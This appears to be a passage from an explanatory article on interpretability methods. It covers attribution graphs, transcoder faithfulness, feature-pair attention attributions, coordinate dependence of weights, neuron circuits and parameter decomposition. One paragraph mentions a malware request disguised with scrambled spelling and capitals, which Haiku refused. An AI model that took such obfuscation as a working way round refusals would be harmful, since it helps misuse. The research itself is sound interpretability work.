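| Replacement score | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation between influence in the graph and the effect of ablation | 0.72 |
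| Cosine similarity of the effects of a change, one layer later | about 0.8 |

The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence traced all the way from the output to the prompt's tokens. The values are for the 18-layer model's largest cross-layer transcoder on a sentence from a patent document. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which proposes a newer kind of cross-layer transcoder, still uses both scores to evaluate its circuits.

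The researchers obtained the correlation of 0.72 by removing every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measuring the effect on later features. In the last test, they made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two models' activations had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The differences grew substantially over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Graphs are therefore less reliable for long chains of features than for short ones.

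Error nodes can leave very little of a graph to interpret, because they feed other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced back from the output stops there. In one example, Haiku refused a request for malware that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had activated the refusal features.

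### Why they started with single prompts

Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was their "primary motivation for studying attribution graphs". Fewer than one in 100,000 of the 18-layer model's 10 million features are active on any one token. An inactive source feature contributes nothing, and the graph leaves out inactive targets, so a large weight between two features that are never active together can't appear in it, even without a separate filter.

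This also removes some connections that matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question is about a familiar person. Haiku answers partly because these features are inactive, but they do not appear in the graph by default. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

A graph for one prompt may not describe how the model does similar tasks. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced circuits for many versions of the task with two names in three models. It found no single circuit for the task, and the circuits varied systematically with the prompt's wording. Studying prompts separately can reveal such differences, but researchers then need many graphs to describe the task as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues say the eventual goal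 is a circuit that holds for every input, and that their graphs fall short of it.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Fixing the attention patterns can leave out the most interesting part of a computation. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph has a direct edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that Haiku repeated a word from earlier in the prompt but not why it attended to that word.

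Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this in July 2025. Before an attention head decides how much one token should take from another, it calculates a score

score = qᵀWk

where q is the residual stream at the token that receives information, k is the stream at the token that might supply it, and W is a fixed grid of weights. If q is a sum of features with activations fᵢ and directions uᵢ, and k is a sum of features with activations gⱼ and directions vⱼ, the score becomes

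score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (uᵢᵀWvⱼ)

plus similar terms for biases and errors. The score is *bilinear*, which means that it is linear in q when k is fixed and linear in k when q is fixed.

Each term depends on a pair of features. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the number in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Removing either feature removes the whole contribution, as with the product y = ab. Attributing the contribution to the pair avoids dividing it between the two features. Ge and colleagues had used the same formula in 2024. In their "WebM" example, the attention came mainly from a "Web" feature at one token paired with a "previous token was Web" feature at the other.

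The drawback is a much longer list. If 100 features are active at each of two tokens, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for those tokens. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to an edge, so researchers know which heads to examine.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the calculation of these heads' attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. This required changing about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, possibly because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When the researchers held the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.

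The earlier graphs could miss why a model gave a particular answer. For example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graphs for both questions had strong inputs from similar features on "banana" and did not clearly show why the answers differed. But different heads carried those inputs. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it does not, and pairs of colour and banana features largely determine which group does so. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in these heads' scores changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No".

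These attributions explain the scores, but the amount of attention also depends on competition between tokens. The *softmax* function turns a token's score s into a share of attention by dividing eˢ by the sum of eˢ over all available tokens. If only two tokens are available, with scores of 3 and 1, the first gets about 88 per cent of the attention. If the second score rises to 3, the first token gets only 50 per cent, although its own score and the pairs contributing to it are unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing tokens but have no automatic way to find the important ones. The method in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* accounts for this competition.

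Kamath and colleagues also gave up some of the original method's exactness when they replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which they did to track individual attention heads. Attributions through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, so they may hold only very close to the particular prompt.

### When the substitute works differently

A substitute can reproduce a model's outputs by a different method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that comparing outputs tests behaviour and cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same results. Interventions help because researchers measure their effects in the original model. If suppressing a "Texas" feature and adding a "California" one changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the original model responds to those directions, but it might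 not calculate them in the way the graph shows.

This can happen even in very simple cases. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a network that calculates the absolute value of each input separately. With varied data, the transcoders learned the correct method. When one combination of inputs made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder added a feature that detected that combination and produced its answer, although the original network handles it like any other. In this example, the feature disappeared when training rewarded the transcoder for responding to small input changes as the original network did. Olah presents the work as preliminary.

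*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that there is an additional reason why cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts. Its test network has four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer checks whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and the second checks whether both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on this transcoder would omit the second step, which the original network needs.

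The training penalty encourages this because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, the combined length is only twice what it would be for one layer, whereas four separate features would each incur their own penalty. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

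The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. A longer post on this work examines how Gemma-2-2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The graph from per-layer transcoders includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs and features for words about selling. The cross-layer graph goes almost directly from early features to the answer, which suggests that the model has memorised the licence.

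Suppressing the verb features made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers invented. This is good evidence that the model uses those directions for more than one memorised text. But the researchers concede that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the cross-layer graph could still be right about the MIT licence. They propose separately penalising what a feature writes to each layer, but did not test this. A commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 found little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

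## Whether weights and activations are less of a human construct

A researcher has to choose a rule for computing attributions, and often a baseline. Weights and activations seem different, because training sets the weights and the forward pass produces the activations. If so, a picture of weights or activations shows something in the model, while a picture of attributions partly reflects the researcher's choices.

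### What anyone can read off

Two researchers who download the same network have the same weights. If they run it on the same photograph, they also record the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, without having to choose a rule or a baseline. Attributing a neuron's output does require such choices, so they can get different scores without either making a mistake.

Weights also don't depend on the input, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls them a network's most natural global components. These points are correct about recording the numbers, but they don't establish that a weight of 3 means anything by itself.

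### The same function with different numbers

Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and the output

y = v × ReLU(wx)

Here are two versions of it, both with x = 1:

| | Weight in (w) | Activation | Weight out (v) | Direct contribution | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Second version | 20 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 6 |

The two versions give the same output for every x, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. In a larger ReLU network, we can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, using a different c for each unit. This changes the weights and activations but not the function the network computes.

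On this test, some attributions are more stable than weights and activations. The direct contribution is 6 in both versions, and removing the hidden unit lowers the output by 6 in both. But the gradient of y with respect to the activation is 3 in one version and 0.3 in the other.

Rescaling affects any picture that compares units. A diagram that leaves out weights below 1 would include the connection from the hidden unit to the output in the first version and omit it in the second. A channel could also move up or down the list in a semantic dictionary. But the photographs that most activate a unit stay the same, because multiplying all its activations by 10 doesn't change their order.

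Many training procedures favour the first version, however, because they penalise the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 for the first version and about 400 for the second. Among equivalent versions, the penalty is smallest when both weights are about 2.45. The sizes of trained weights therefore depend on both what the network computes and how it was trained.

Swish does not scale the way ReLU does, but the neurons with two inputs, whose activation is Swish(gate) × in, can still be rescaled, because we can multiply the weights for the in value by c and divide the output weights by c. The factor c can even be negative. For the neuron that promotes "again", c = −1 would flip the sign of every activation without changing the model's behaviour.

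### Queries, keys and rotations

Attention heads allow more freedom. The grid W in the earlier formula for attention scores is usually a product of two stored matrices:

W = W_QᵀW_K

The query matrix, W_Q, acts on the token that receives information, and the key matrix, W_K, acts on the token that might supply it. The attention scores depend on these matrices only through their product. If we multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the inverse of Mᵀ, the changes cancel and the scores stay the same. Two heads that do the same thing can therefore have query matrices that look completely different when plotted.

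Many models restrict this freedom with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys by angles that depend on the distance between the two tokens. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write the product for such a model as

W = W_QᵀRW_K

where R is the rotation for a given distance. The changes now cancel only if Mᵀ and R can swap places at every distance. In the model they study, queries and keys have 128 entries per head. Without RoPE, M would have 128 × 128 = 16,384 free numbers. With a different speed of rotation for each of the 64 pairs, it has only 128, one rotation and one scaling for each pair.

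To rotate the whole residual stream, we multiply every matrix that writes to it (including the embeddings) by a rotation and every matrix that reads from it (including the final output matrix) by the reverse rotation. Normalisation steps divide the stream by a measure of its size, which a rotation doesn't change, but they often also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. Before rotating, we have to merge those constants, and any step that subtracts the average, into the matrices that read the result.

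This change alters attributions to single coordinates. Suppose a two-coordinate stream has the value (3, 4) and a later unit applies weights (1, 1) to it. The direct contributions are 3 and 4. If we rotate the stream so that its value becomes (5, 0), the weights become (1.4, −0.2) and the contributions become 7 and 0. The total is still 7, but all of it is now attributed to the first coordinate. An attribution to a coordinate of the residual stream is therefore as arbitrary as the activation there.

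The neurons inside an MLP layer are a less arbitrary choice of units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a set of units a *privileged basis*. A basis is a set of directions that serve as a layer's coordinates, and it is privileged when the architecture encourages features to line up with individual units. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would generally change the function. We can still reorder or rescale ReLU neurons without changing it.

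### Neurons, directions or sparse features

A privileged basis can still be hard to understand, because some neurons are polysemantic. Researchers therefore often study directions found by some other procedure instead of neurons, and their choice of procedure affects what they find. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared four standard procedures on an artificial set of 28 filters that varied in three known ways: the frequency, angle and phase of the stripes they detect. Independent component analysis recovered all three. Principal component analysis missed the angle, and non-negative matrix factorization and the fourth procedure recovered none.

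Dey and colleagues found all seven properties they had expected in the first layer of InceptionV1 when they used independent component analysis, and five when they used principal component analysis. They based these expectations on earlier studies of the neurons, because no numerical test could show which directions were correct. They warn that people are more likely to notice a property they are already looking for.

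Learned directions can be easier to interpret than neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tested this on ResNet-50 with 560 participants. Each participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the first group. People did better with the directions, especially in the deepest layers. Participants could sometimes solve the task just by noticing that one group was all monkeys, for example, so a second experiment matched the kinds of object in the two groups as closely as possible.

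The same study found that removing a direction lowered the class score more than removing a neuron, and concluded that the model relies more on the directions. That comparison probably favours directions, since one direction can include many neurons. The directions also required more human choices than the neurons. For each of 80 neurons, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most, applied NMF to the layer's activations on them, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. The resulting directions could have been different if the researchers had used other photographs.

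In language models, the usual argument against neurons is that explaining any behaviour takes too many of them. Arora and colleagues dispute this. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard test in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb, as in "The parents … are". For circuits of different sizes, they measured two things:

- *Faithfulness* is how much of the model's preference for the right verb remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average activation. A perfect score is 1.
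- *Completeness* is how much remains when the circuit itself is set to its average. A perfect score is 0.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, so neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Two choices had made neurons look worse in earlier work. First, researchers had often used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after the layer had mixed its neurons' signals together and written them into the residual stream. We can rotate these coordinates freely, and circuits made from them were about 100 times larger than circuits made from the neurons' own activations.

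The other choice was the attribution rule that selected the circuit. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than sparse features did. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to a rule called RelP, which fixes the attention patterns and other nonlinear factors at their values on the current input, then multiplies each activation by its gradient. When two activations are multiplied together, RelP assigns half the credit to each. The comparison between neurons and sparse features therefore depended on how the researchers defined attribution, although they tested the finished circuits on the original model.

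They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, changing just one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. But they had excluded 12 neurons by hand, and they concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

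These studies use different models and standards, so their results can both be true. People found learned directions easier to recognise than neurons in ResNet-50, while in Llama, neurons reproduced behaviour as well as sparse features did. Neither result shows that a network has one correct set of units.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Another approach avoids choosing units for the activations and divides up the weights instead. Recall the network that stores three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Its matrix has one column for each feature, so we can write it as a sum of three matrices that each keep one column:

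| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dimension | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second dimension | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

If only feature 1 is present, the matrix containing just the first column gives the same final output as the full matrix. Each piece could therefore plausibly be one *mechanism*, a step in the network's algorithm. Standard methods such as NMF could not find all three pieces, because they can find at most as many pieces as there are dimensions, and there are only two dimensions here.

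Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method for finding such pieces, called *attribution-based parameter decomposition*. It treats all the weights of a network as one long list and looks for components that add up to it. As few components as possible should be needed on each input, and each should be simple, which means that it involves few directions and few layers. Training repeats these steps:

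1. Run the network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output.
2. Keep only the components with the highest attributions and add them together to make a reduced network.
3. Adjust the components so that the reduced network's output gets closer to the original's, while all of them together still add up to the original weights.

The method uses attributions to decide how to divide the weights, which counts against the view that weights are free of the problems with attributions. Braun and colleagues used gradients because testing every combination of components would have taken far too much computation. They note that the gradient estimates can be poor, and suggest integrated gradients as one alternative.

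They tested the method on toy networks where they had good reason to expect a particular answer. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components pointed in almost the same directions as the network's columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6 per cent too short. Another network used 50 neurons to calculate 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. The method found a component for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. Some components also contained part of a second function, more often when the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

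The method often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer, and each component could take up as much memory as the whole network. Braun and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with how they measure simplicity. They count the independent directions in each layer's matrix, so the same computation can count as more complex if a network spreads it over two layers. They would prefer a measure that depends only on the algorithm, but did not have one.

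### Doing without attributions

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for components with the same three properties in a different way. As Bushnaq and colleagues describe it, the method trains a second network to predict how important each component is on each input, then checks the predictions by removing random amounts of the components rated unimportant. It also divides each matrix into simpler pieces:

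W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, V, and writes another, U. There can be more pieces than dimensions.

Bushnaq and colleagues' own version adds an adversary, which searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage. They include it because a decomposition could otherwise match the network's outputs without showing how the network works. For example, someone could invent a separate component for each training example, with weights that give the right output on that example, and add one last component to make the total match the original weights. This decomposition reproduces the network perfectly on the training data if only the chosen component is active, but fails when other components are switched on too, as they would be by the adversary.

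They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components were in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token. Many had recognisable roles. For example, one component of a key matrix was important on the word "it", and a pair of components in the query and key matrices directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. The original model's loss was 2.71, compared with 2.72 using all the components and 2.94 using only those that mattered on each token. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training, so the reduced version performs considerably worse.

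The adversarial search also found that some combinations of components rated unimportant can ruin the output. The divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that perfect resistance to such a search is desirable, since it can exploit random interference that rarely matters in practice. They have no fully satisfying answer to how much resistance is enough, but suggest that it should depend on which changes researchers expect to make.

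It is also uncertain whether the components belong to the model or to the method. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many components as in their main run, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the 10,000 above). Transcoders, by contrast, used more features whenever more were available. The stable count suggests that the network, rather than the researcher, largely determines the number of components.

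But the components changed with the random starting point. On average, a component from one run had a cosine similarity of 0.28 to its closest match in another, well above the 0.012 measured before training but far below the 1 of a perfect match. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent, with a similarity of 0.81 for their directions, compared with about 0.5 for the directions that the components read and write. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a whole space of equally good sets of mechanisms rather than a single correct one.

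The researchers also return to attributions at the end of the process, when they use gradients to draw attribution graphs showing how components influence one another on a particular prompt. They point out that nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph, because it shows how strongly one component influenced another but not the function that connects them.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

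Suppose we ignore how the weights are divided and ask only for the smallest circuit that reproduces some behaviour. There may still be more than one. Take the OR unit from earlier,

y = a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1)

and suppose that a and b are both copies of an input x, which is always 0 or 1. If we keep a and set b to zero, y equals x. If we keep b and set a to zero, y also equals x. Both circuits are equally small and make no mistakes. The full network uses both copies, so a researcher who reports either circuit has left out half of what happens.

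One circuit can also have more than one interpretation. The AND unit from earlier, ReLU(a + b − 1), computes AND only if 1 stands for "true". If 0 stands for "true", the same unit computes OR, because its output is 0 whenever at least one input is 0. The unit's weights and activations don't determine which interpretation is right. That depends on how later parts of the network use its output, and sometimes both interpretations fit that use.

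Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that these are not isolated cases. They trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation, which is possible only at that scale. Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm and search for activations that match it. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, single circuits had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm matched different parts of the network.

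Tiny networks that learn logical functions may be unusually ambiguous, because they have so few inputs on which two explanations could differ. But Drori's pruned circuits suggest that language models are ambiguous too, since many of the circuits did well on the original sentences but not on new ones. Testing on more sentences could at least rule out some of these circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Anyone who thinks understanding requires a unique explanation will need stricter criteria than reproducing the network's behaviour.

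### Coordinates and what happened

A defender of weights and activations can reply that the choice of coordinates affects only how a computation is described. The same temperature is 20 degrees in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit, but nobody concludes that temperature is a human construct. The hidden unit with an activation of 2 and the one with an activation of 20 are likewise two descriptions of the same computation. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly regard their components as a different set of coordinates for the same weights.

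The reply is strong for rescaling and rotation, because we can undo both. Anyone who knows that c is 10 can turn the second version of the small network back into the first. Attribution scores are different, because we can't convert integrated gradients scores into Shapley values without going back to the network. For example, a neuron with no bias and direct contributions of 0.33 and 0.27 would get the same integrated gradients scores as the worked neuron, but its Shapley values would also be 0.33 and 0.27, instead of the worked neuron's 0.35 and 0.25.

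The reply is weaker for sparse features. A sparse dictionary only approximates the activations, and a virtual weight between two of its features depends on which dictionary the researchers trained. Components of the weights are an intermediate case. Together with a small remainder, they add up exactly to the original matrices, but the claim that 205 of them matter on a given token depends on how the researchers split the matrices and what they count as unimportant.

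Some attributions do not depend on the coordinates either. Removing the hidden unit, for example, lowers the output by 6 in both versions of the small network. This is an attribution by single ablation, with a baseline of zero. The weight of 3 and the activation of 2, which anyone can read directly from the first version, do change when somebody rescales the network.
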